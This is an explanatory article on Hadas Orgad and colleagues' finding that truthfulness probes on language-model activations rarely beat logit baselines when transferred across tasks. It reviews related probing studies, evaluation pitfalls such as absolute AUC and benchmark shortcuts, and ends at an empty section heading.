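# Hadas Orgad on Why Truthfulness Probes Fail to Generalize Across Tasks

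## What is a truthfulness probe, and who claimed that truth has a single direction?

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to detect a language model's mistakes from its internal activations. They found that a classifier trained on one dataset rarely does better on another than a simple method that uses the model's output scores. They concluded that language models encode several distinct notions of truth, rather than the single universal one that some earlier work had proposed.

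Hadas Orgad, the first author, did her PhD at the Technion in Israel under Yonatan Belinkov and is now a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, according to her Schmidt Sciences profile. She works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

### Activations, probes and AUC

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) use the example "Mike Trout plays for the". The model turns each of the five tokens into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates each token's vector using its current value and the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "plays" can contain information about "Mike" and "Trout" but not about "for". A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation,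 or hidden state. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it typically holds about 4,000 numbers. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. In this example, "Angels" should get a high probability.

A probe takes one activation and predicts something about the text behind it. The usual choice is logistic regression:

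p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and does not change the language model. Suppose each activation had only two numbers and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = 0. If "Paris is in France" produces the activation (1.5, 0.5), the weighted sum is 2.5 and the probe outputs 0.92, so it predicts "true". If "Paris is in Japan" produces (−0.5, 1), the sum is −2 and the output is 0.12.

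The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. Moving an activation along w raises the probe's output, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the output unchanged. When true and false items separate along such a direction, researchers call it a truth direction. They disagree about whether a direction that works on one dataset also works on another. Transfer is a probe's performance on a dataset outside its training data.

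Many of the papers measure performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect answers 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. An AUC well under 0.5 means that the probe's scores track correctness with the sign reversed, which matters for negated sentences.

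### From held-out topics to a direction

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) guessed that a model needs some record of whether the last sentence was true to continue a text well, because a writer who has just stated a falsehood tends to go on differently from one who has stated a fact. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Most came from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing 1 with another element's number, 34, makes it false. They fed the statements to two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, trained a classifier on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth.

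At the best layer, accuracy on the held-out topic averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, against 50% for guessing. Prompting OPT for a verdict, with a few labelled examples, reached only 54%. The Llama 2 results ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models have an internal representation of whether a statement is accurate. They did not claim a truth direction, and their method could not have established one. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can draw curved boundaries, while logistic regression draws a flat one. Holding out a topic is also a fairly mild test, because the subject matter changes but nearly all the statements in every topic are short affirmative sentences, most of them built from templates.

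Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already come at the problem from the other end, with no labels at all. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the logic of negation. For a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?", they build two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and run both through the model. Before training they subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the final word. The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, and training minimises the sum of two penalties:

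consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A useless probe that outputs 0.5 for every input would satisfy this perfectly, so the confidence loss rules it out by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

If a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 on the cat question, its consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and its confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The probe that gives 0.5 for both has a higher total loss, 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. CCS answers the question by averaging p⁺ with 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, so the answer is "Yes". But a probe with the values swapped, 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", also has a total loss of 0.05. The losses identify an axis but not which end of it is true, and for their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

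They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets that ranged from film reviews and news topics to logical inference and common-sense questions. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for prompting the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. (These averages exclude one model, T0, because its training had included most of the test datasets.) They then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on every other. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, marginally better than training CCS on each test dataset. From this they inferred that "models may have a task-agnostic representation related to what is true". The heading over that passage omits the "may", but they defended the hedged claim. The transfer is striking given how different the tasks are, though the accuracy was modest. On GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the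 same general design as the GPT and Llama families, CCS was about 62% accurate.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether language models have a unified linear representation of truth, a single direction that spans different topics and sentence structures. They studied the Llama 2 family using deliberately plain statements written in fixed templates. Separate datasets cover which countries cities are in, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Other datasets contain negations of these statements, or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or".

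To find out where to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on a false statement and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from a matching true statement. An activation mattered if replacing it moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Some of the influential activations encoded the city's name, and others held the answer itself. The rest were over the end of the statement and its full stop, where Marks and Tegmark trained their probes.

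Besides logistic regression and CCS they used something simpler. Average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺), average those of the false ones (μ⁻), and take the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The vector θ is the candidate truth direction. The reason for preferring it to the direction found by logistic regression is geometric. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the training examples. If an unrelated feature partly overlaps with truth in activation space, that boundary tilts to avoid the interference. The tilted direction classifies well but isn't the direction along which the model stores truth.

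Probes transferred well in the larger models. Those trained only on number comparisons, with both "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences, classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy with every probing technique. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting how probable a text is. They trained probes on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings, and these did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets. That makes sense for negated sentences, because the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false.

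None of this shows that the model uses the direction, since a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the output. To test whether it does, they gave the model a translation statement, asked whether it was true, and added θ to the relevant activations if the statement was false or subtracted it if the statement was true. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones (or the reverse). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from the city statements scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.13 and 0.19, although both probes classified the translations about equally well.

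This is the best early evidence that a direction learned on one kind of statement has some effect on another. But the direction from the likely/unlikely text, which is not about truth, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation statements, and they list it among their open questions. The intervention test therefore separates "true" from "probable" less cleanly than the classification tests do.

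### Who claimed universality

The conclusion Marks and Tegmark drew is that "at sufficient scale, LLMs linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements". Both ends of that sentence carry a restriction, one on the size of the model and one on the kind of text. They also reported that the axes separating true from false in different datasets "align often, but not always". At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis for city statements and the axis for their negations stood roughly at right angles. (Their acknowledgements thank Orgad for suggestions.)

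Orgad and colleagues attribute the universal claim to two papers, *The Geometry of Truth* and *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The second is a less obvious choice, because its probes predict whether a question can be answered from the accompanying passage, not whether something is true. Slobodkin and colleagues gave three models questions from three reading-comprehension datasets, some of them unanswerable from the passage, and trained logistic regression probes on the last-layer activation of the first token of the model's reply. Every probe scored above 75 on the dataset it was trained on, measured by F1, a 0-to-100 score that combines how many unanswerable questions a classifier catches with how many of the questions it flags are in fact unanswerable. Scores fell on the other two datasets, but stayed well above what a probe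 could get from the model's first layer, before any processing of context. When they erased the answerability information from one model's activations, that model's own F1 at recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2.

They concluded that the probes largely find an abstract answerability subspace that goes beyond the shallow features of any one dataset. They were therefore claiming generality across datasets, but for answerability, which is related to truth but distinct from it. A model can give a wrong answer to an answerable question, and the labels used for these probes don't reflect whether the model's answer was correct.

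Orgad does not attribute the universal claim to Azaria and Mitchell or to Burns and colleagues. This is plainly right for Azaria and Mitchell, but Burns and colleagues are a closer call. Their "task-agnostic representation" comes nearer than anything in Slobodkin's paper to the idea Orgad set out to test, and their datasets include sentiment and inference tasks like those in her ten-dataset experiment. Perhaps she left them out because they hedged their claim with "may". Orgad's paper also lists both works it credits with the universal claim among those with mixed results on transfer, where performance drops on new datasets but stays above chance. So the position she argues against is somewhat stronger than what any one of these papers asserted.

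### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had raised an objection before *The Geometry of Truth* came out. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on a larger Llama model and got similarly good results on held-out topics. Then they negated the test sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell from 81–83%, depending on the layer, to 37–41% on scientific facts, and from 72–77% to 43–56% on companies. Adding the original affirmative sentences and other negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–63%.

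A probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%, so scores below 50% mean that these probes had picked up something whose relation to truth tends to flip when "not" is added to a sentence. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it is what they call "close association". Beijing is associated with China whether a sentence affirms the link or denies it, so a probe that detects the association will be right about affirmative sentences and wrong about negated ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found that the axes separating true from false for affirmative and negated sentences pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then were at right angles, then lined up in later layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found much the same in a newer Llama model, where probes trained on affirmative sentences had an AUC near 0 on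 negated ones in layers 4 to 10 and transferred well from the middle layers on. Depth can't fully explain the low scores, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed the last, fourth-from-last and eighth-from-last of 60 layers.

CCS did no better in their tests. On pairs made of a simple sentence and its negation, accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%, even though the losses were close to zero. At two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation. They gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 or more and negated ones 0.04 or less. A probe that does this is consistent and confident, so its loss is low. Subtracting the averages was meant to hide the grammatical difference but failed to do so here.

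Levinstein and Herrmann thought that better data might fix these failures but that a deeper problem would remain. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and on such statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A supervised probe could be tracking any of them. Training without labels does not help, because the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1, so this property satisfies the consistency loss just as truth does. *The Geometry of Truth* addresses part of the problem with its negated sentences and its likely-text control, but Marks and Tegmark say that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

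### Statements the model reads and answers it writes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns text that a researcher wrote and the model only read, whereas Orgad's probes work on answers that the model produced itself. Poulis and colleagues call the first case input-truth and the second output-truth. They classify Orgad's paper as studying output-truth, and their own paper and the earlier work on truth directions as studying input-truth.

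When a model reads statements, the researcher chooses which are false, often by a random swap, and every model gets the same false statements. If the model writes answers instead, the false examples are its own mistakes. These tend to be plausible errors on questions that are hard for that model, so a probe can score well by detecting difficulty or low confidence without representing whether the answer is true.

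Of these early authors, only Azaria and Mitchell tested both statements a model reads and statements it writes. They took the classifier they had trained on read statements and tested it on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Accuracy was at best 64% at first, and reached 71% after they raised the score a sentence needed to count as true. The AUC of 0.76 suggests that much of the shortfall came from a badly placed threshold rather than a missing signal. The test covered few sentences and only one model, so it is weak evidence that a probe trained on statements a model reads also works on statements it writes.

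In their appendix, Marks and Tegmark deliberately exclude correct question answering from what they mean by truth. They give "What country is Paris in? France" as an example of a text that, for their purposes, has no truth value. In Orgad's datasets, the model answers questions, and each answer is labeled right or wrong.

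## What did Orgad and her co-authors test, and what did they find?

Orgad and her colleagues tested four models on questions from ten datasets, which they chose to require different abilities. The models were Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions.

TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies make the model answer from memory. TriviaQA has trivia questions, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and Movies, which the team compiled, has questions about who played a given character in a given film. Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and a second version of HotpotQA supply Wikipedia documents with each question to test whether the model uses them. In Winogrande and Winobias, the model must decide what a pronoun refers to. In Winogrande, it might have to work out that if a trophy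 won't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, "it" is the trophy. Winobias uses sentences involving professions and gender stereotypes. For example, when a developer argues with a designer because "she" dislikes the design, "she" is the developer. The other three tasks are natural language inference (NLI), deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; arithmetic word problems (Math); and judging whether a film review on IMDB is positive.

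Movies also serves as a control because all its questions follow one template. If transfer depended on the variety of the training questions, a probe trained on Movies should do badly on all other tasks. If transfer depended on the type of error, the probe should still work on other factual questions.

### From a free-form answer to a label

Orgad and colleagues let the model write its answer freely, as it would for a user, whereas earlier studies often forced it to answer in a single token. They always took the highest-scoring next token. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right answer before any wrong alternative. This rule rejected some correct answers on Natural Questions, so they used a language model to grade those answers. They dropped refusals, which are easy to recognise as failures.

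When a model answers in free-form text, researchers have to choose which token to probe. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model might reply that it is Hartford, an iconic city, and then move on to another subject before the last token. Orgad and colleagues therefore probed the exact answer tokens, in this case "Hartford". They define these as the tokens whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring any text that follows.

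To find these tokens, they used simple rules when the possible answers were few. For open questions, they saved computation by first searching the reply for the known correct answer. If it wasn't there, they prompted Mistral-7b-instruct to extract the answer, up to five times, and discarded the question if this failed. So on open questions they mostly located correct answers by matching and incorrect ones by prompting, a difference that a probe could in principle pick up. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA examples, the four models succeeded in extracting answers from their own replies 95% to 99% of the time, so a detector that does not know the correct answer could also locate answers by prompting.

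The probe is a logistic regression with the standard settings of a common software library. Its input is the output of a layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Probing other parts of the layer made no significant difference. Most datasets had 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, but Winobias had only about 1,500 of each, and Math had about 2,000 training and 650 test examples.

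### The gain within each dataset

Probing the exact answer worked much better. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the AUC was 0.71 at the last token the model wrote and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer. The table gives this model's results on all ten datasets, with each probe trained and tested on the same dataset. The final column is the logit baseline that Orgad and colleagues later subtract.

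| Dataset | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer | Logit baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Movies | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA with context | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions with context | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Winogrande | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| NLI | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Math | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
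| IMDB | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The probe at the exact answer beats every method based on output scores in both instruct models, but there are exceptions in the base models. With base Mistral on TriviaQA, the lowest token probability within the exact answer scores 0.85, while the probe scores 0.84. On NLI, the average logit of the exact answer scores 0.93, and the probe again scores 0.84.

Orgad and colleagues also mapped where the signal is strongest. It is strong right after the question, before the model has written anything, which they take to reflect the model's general ability to answer that question. It then fades, peaks at the exact answer and rises again somewhat towards the end. Probes work best on the middle or later layers. This pattern holds in nearly all the datasets and models, and they suggest that it reflects a general mechanism. Taken alone, these results would seem to support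 a universal encoding of truth.

### Training on one task and testing on another

In the transfer test, they used each dataset in turn as the target. They found the layer and token where a probe works best on the target, trained probes at that location on each of the other datasets, and tested them on the target. Choosing the location this way requires labelled examples from the target, which someone using a probe on a new task would not have. On the other hand, the best location for the target may not be the best one for the training dataset.

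They scored each pair of datasets with what they call the absolute AUC:

max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

A probe with an AUC of 0.2 ranks incorrect answers above correct ones 80% of the time, so its absolute AUC is 0.8. Absolute AUC accounts for the possibility that a signal is present in two datasets but with its sign reversed. This is reasonable for testing whether two tasks share an axis, but it overstates how useful such a probe would be in practice, because a user would need labels from the new task to know to reverse it.

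Most of the raw transfer scores exceeded 0.5, which Orgad and colleagues write agrees at first glance with the earlier reports of a shared direction. But useless probes can also average above 0.5, because an absolute AUC can't be lower than that. For example, three probes with AUCs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 average 0.5, but their absolute AUCs are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.57. A reader raised the same point on the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research. One of the authors agreed that subtracting 0.5 would make sense, and explained that they had kept the raw values for simplicity and coloured 0.5 white in the chart.

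Two later papers show how misleading the absolute score can be. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which includes reproducing Orgad's published performance among its preliminary checks, applied a general truthfulness probe to fake citations in an 8-billion-parameter model and got an AUC of 0.434. On Orgad's scale that becomes 0.566, which would count as some generalization, but a probe that used no labels did about equally well. The study's main test, on a 70-billion-parameter model, is still to come. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier only on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" sentences and tested it on their "smaller than" sentences. It got every one wrong, presumably because a pair of numbers that makes one kind of sentence true makes the other false. Reversing its output would give a perfect score, even though the classifier had no access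 to activations.

So raw scores above 0.5 are weak evidence of a shared truth signal, and Orgad and colleagues were right to ask for more.

### Subtracting the logit baseline

Their comparison was with a detector that sees only the model's output scores. It takes the lowest logit among the k tokens of the exact answer:

s = min(ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ)

If a model writes "Hartford" as two tokens with logits of 18 and 25, the answer's score is 18. Answers with higher scores are treated as more likely to be correct. This detector needs no training, so it has nothing to transfer between datasets. For each pair of datasets, Orgad and her co-authors subtracted the detector's AUC on the target dataset from the probe's AUC.

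How much a probe improves on the logit baseline depends on the target dataset. Suppose a probe trained on another dataset scores 0.75. On HotpotQA, where Mistral-7b-instruct's logit baseline is 0.77, that score is 0.02 below the baseline, so the probe adds nothing. On Winobias, where the baseline is 0.53, the same score is 0.22 above it.

The transferred probes rarely did better than the logits, so Orgad and colleagues inferred that most of the apparent generalization came from information already visible in the output. They write, "Past evidence for generalization may therefore have been overstated."

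A difference near zero means more on some datasets than on others. A probe trained on HotpotQA scores 0.85 on that dataset, only 0.08 above the baseline. The gap is also 0.10 or less on TriviaQA, Movies, IMDB and HotpotQA with context. A transferred probe would normally do worse than one trained on the target, so on these five datasets it could retain most of the signal and still show a difference of about zero. Winobias is a much better test because the gap there is 0.39, so a difference of zero would mean that the transferred probe is barely better than guessing.

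There is also a problem with the inference from equal scores to equal information. Take two correct answers, A and B, and two incorrect ones, C and D:

| Answer | Probe score | Logit score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| B (correct) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| C (incorrect) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D (incorrect) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The probe ranks C above B, and the logits rank D above A. Each gets three of the four pairs right, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But they make different mistakes, and adding their scores separates the answers perfectly. Orgad and colleagues compare only the AUCs. To show that a transferred probe has learned only what the logits already contain, they would have to combine the two and find no improvement, or test the probe on answers with similar logits.

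Even if the probe and the logits did carry the same information, the tasks could still have something in common internally. The probe uses activations, not output scores, so if it matches the logits on a new task, it may have found a direction that encodes the model's confidence, and that direction could well be shared across tasks. Orgad's main point would still hold, because the shared signal would be confidence rather than truth. The subtraction removes the need to explain the raw transfer by a universal truth direction, but it doesn't rule one out.

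### What did transfer

After the subtraction, probes still transferred between some pairs of datasets, both among tasks that rely on recalling facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) and among those that Orgad and colleagues class as common-sense reasoning (Winobias, Winogrande and NLI). They therefore describe the truth signal as "skill-specific". The inclusion of Movies in the factual group suggests that the type of error matters more than the variety of the questions.

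The evidence for the factual group looks stronger because its logit baselines are between 0.74 and 0.77, so a probe has to be fairly good to beat them. On the common-sense datasets, the baselines are between 0.48 and 0.54, which is roughly guessing. Orgad and colleagues call this baseline their strongest, and on average it is the best of the methods they tried that use logits directly, but others do better on these three datasets. Taking the lowest logit over the whole reply, instead of only the exact answer, gives 0.59 on Winobias and 0.61 on Winogrande, and the average logit over the whole reply gives 0.64 on NLI. With those baselines, the advantage of any transferred probe would shrink by 0.06 to 0.13. Because Winogrande's original baseline is 0.48 and the absolute AUC is at least 0.5, even a useless probe would come out 0.02 ahead unless the baseline were reversed too.

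Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) provide independent support for the factual group. They probed activations after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything, in three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions predicted whether the model would answer correctly on other knowledge datasets. They did so better than baselines that had no access to activations, and better than the confidence the models stated in words. The probes did poorly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

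That last result makes one of Orgad's findings more puzzling. In her experiment, probes trained on TriviaQA work better on Math than probes trained on Math work on TriviaQA. Trivia and arithmetic have no obvious skill in common, and Orgad and colleagues do not explain the pattern. Dataset size may play some part, since a probe has about 4,000 weights to fit and Math has only about 2,000 training examples. That could explain why Math probes transfer badly, but not why TriviaQA probes transfer to Math at all. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' result does not directly contradict Orgad's, because they probed the end of the question, not the answer.

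### Same place, different directions

The signal can appear at the same points in every task even though the probes don't transfer, because the map of where the signal is strong comes from probes trained separately for each task. The map shows that information about correctness is available at a given token, but not that it takes the same form in each task. Suppose activations at the exact answer token had only two numbers. The first is high for correct trivia answers, the second is high for correct sentiment labels, and neither is related to correctness on the other task. The trivia probe would learn the weights (1, 0) and the sentiment probe (0, 1). Each would score perfectly on its own task, at the same layer and token, but only 0.5 on the other.

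Orgad and colleagues go further, arguing that models solve different problems with different internal circuits and likewise have "many 'skill-specific' truthfulness mechanisms rather than universal ones", each corresponding to a different notion of truth. They call the representation of truthfulness "multifaceted". The claim about mechanisms is an analogy, since they measured how well probes classify answers but did not trace the computations that produce the signal in any task. The experiment most directly supports the conclusion that a direction fitted to one task is usually a poor error detector for a task of a different kind.

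Orgad and her co-authors say that disentangling the mechanisms needs further work and that some patterns may reflect hidden links between unrelated tasks. They also say that choosing other layers and tokens, or training on several datasets at once, might improve transfer. The other three models gave broadly similar results, but with notable differences, which led the researchers to suggest that models may encode truthfulness in different ways. All ten tasks have clear correct answers, and the study did not cover open-ended writing. On their project website, the researchers say that there is no universal encoding "like we might have hoped", and ask whether the different types of truthfulness could be mapped instead.

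### Orgad's advice, then and since

Orgad and her colleagues advise training a probe for a specific task, using the exact answer tokens, and building it into the system for that task. A probe for mathematical calculations, for instance, could warn users about unreliable results or trigger a correction. They see particular value in fields like medicine and law, where reliability matters most. They recommend caution about using a probe on unrelated tasks. In the rest of the paper, they also use task-specific probes to predict types of error and to pick the best of several sampled answers.

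Orgad, Barez and colleagues later proposed a stricter standard for interpretability research in a position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). They would judge the research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. One of their examples is detecting errors from a model's activations, which can help users decide when to trust an answer, or help a system decide whether to return it or pass the question to another method. The passages on error detection do not discuss transfer between tasks, but two of the paper's general criteria are that a method should outperform standard baselines and generalize beyond the setting in which researchers developed it. Most of the transferred probes in Orgad's 2024 experiment would fail both criteria.

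## Could the probes have failed for reasons other than separate notions of truth?

A probe can fail on a new dataset even if the model encodes truth the same way there as in the training data. The probe may have learned a quirk of its training data, or it may read a layer where the shared signal has not yet formed. Orgad's models may also have been too small to have a shared signal that larger models do have. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports the same pattern of failure, so the failure itself is fairly well established, and the dispute is over its cause.

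### Quirks of the training data

Logistic regression uses whatever separates the two classes in its training data, whether or not it relates to truth. Suppose a model labels 100 film reviews positive and 100 negative, and 90 of its positive labels are right but only 50 of its negative ones are. A probe that detected only which label the model had given would have an AUC of 0.74 on these reviews but would be useless on trivia questions.

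Real benchmarks contain shortcuts like this. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a set of model-written texts that human annotators had checked for hallucinations. The texts come from three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the data-to-prose texts, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. So Dubanowska and colleagues built a naive classifier that flags every data-to-prose text and nothing else. Its AUC was 0.71. On the same data, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.70, and two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector, scored 0.73 and 0.75. Within individual tasks, the weaker version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-prose texts.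 Detectors fitted to RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset.

Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on a single dataset, so it could not use differences in error rate between tasks, but it could still use differences within the dataset. For example, a model might get most of the stereotypical sentences in Winobias right and most of the others wrong. A probe could then score well just by detecting whether a sentence was stereotypical.

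Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six benchmarks and found that four of the benchmarks put the answer text in the prompt, so a detector can rely on its wording. On HaluEval, one of these four, a score based only on the word overlap between the wrong answer and the reference answer reached an AUC of 0.98. Their own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote the answers itself. Orgad's models did write their own answers, so this artifact shouldn't affect her experiment. Not every good score is an artifact, since on HaluBench, which has no answer text in the prompt, the best supervised probes scored 0.91, against 0.77 for the text baseline.

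The most direct evidence about Orgad's probes comes from TriviaQA, one of her own datasets. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier only on the text of the questions, converted to vectors by a separate embedding model. It predicted, with an AUC of 0.85, whether Mistral 7B Instruct would answer correctly. A direction in Mistral's own activations, taken at the end of the question, scored 0.80. So a detector can do well within TriviaQA without using Mistral's activations.

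Orgad's own results are consistent with the same explanation. At the end of the question, before Mistral-7b-instruct had written any of its answer, her probes already scored 0.76 on TriviaQA, 0.82 on Winobias and 0.72 on Math, compared with 0.85, 0.92 and 0.92 at the exact answer. A good part of what they detect may be the kind of question the model tends to get wrong. There is no reason to expect hard trivia questions to resemble hard pronoun questions, which could explain why the probes generalize poorly. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that such shortcuts inflate many published results, and that the model's awareness of its own knowledge contributes much less than earlier work reported.

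Yet the text-only classifier transferred much worse than the probe on the activations. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested both on questions about which country a city is in, the text classifier scored 0.71 and the probe 0.88. On simple sums, the text classifier scored 0.49 and the probe 0.78. The activations must therefore contain something more general than the quirks of trivia questions.

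*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that probes like these mostly detect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. Some errors arise through much the same process as correct answers, because the model has learned a misleading association with the subject of the question. On such errors, detectors' AUC in Llama fell to between 0.48 and 0.69. A recall signal would explain why Orgad's probes transferred among her factual datasets, and we wouldn't expect it to work on film reviews.

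Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attribute the failure to the model instead of the probe. They rewrote true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation or the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They then measured how improbable each version was under the model. They trained a new probe for every version, which a transfer test does not do. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on Azaria and Mitchell's statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less like the model's training data. The same happened on three other datasets.

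A missing signal can't be the main cause of the failures Orgad found. Probes trained on each of her datasets worked well on that dataset, so the signal was present and probes trained on other datasets missed it. Haller also found that negating the statements did not hurt performance once the researchers had retrained the probe. This suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored poorly on negated sentences because of what the probes had learned, not because the signal was missing.

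### The wrong layer

Poulis and colleagues show that a probe can miss a shared signal if it is applied at the wrong layer. They trace the reversal on negated sentences in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to two directions, one that flips when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the flipping direction explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12, each explains about 33%, and by the middle layers the stable one dominates. A researcher who chose a layer by how well probes score on affirmative statements would not see the problem, because probes are almost perfect on those statements from layer 4 onwards.

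Orgad and colleagues used the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset. This gives some protection against the reversal, because their probes mostly worked best in the middle and later layers, beyond those where it occurs. A full reversal would not have counted as a failure, since they used the absolute AUC, which converts 0.02 to 0.98. Their test could be misleading only at layers where a signal is changing from reversed to aligned and its AUC passes through 0.5.

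A layer that suits the test dataset may suit the training dataset less well. Poulis and colleagues found that probes can detect whether a simple fact is true at earlier layers than they can detect whether a sum is correct. At layer 12, a probe for one-step sums scored only about 0.65 on its own task. If the best layer for TriviaQA comes before the best layer for Math, then a Math probe tested on TriviaQA has to be trained on a weak signal, while a TriviaQA probe tested on Math does not. This would produce the lopsided transfer that Orgad and colleagues could not explain. It also fits another result from Poulis and colleagues, in which a probe trained on one-step sums at layer 25 classified simple factual statements with an average AUC of 0.96. This explanation is a guess, because Poulis and colleagues gave their model finished equations, whereas Orgad and colleagues probed answers that the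 model had already worked out.

Some probes fail to generalize even at a late layer. Poulis and colleagues trained one at layer 25 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." It scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on bare statements also did worse when the question "Is the following correct?" came before the same statements, even though their truth hadn't changed. For the simplest facts, the drop was sharp at some layers. Orgad's ten tasks differ in format as well as in the skills they need, so some of the transfer loss she found may come from format.

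### Models that were too small

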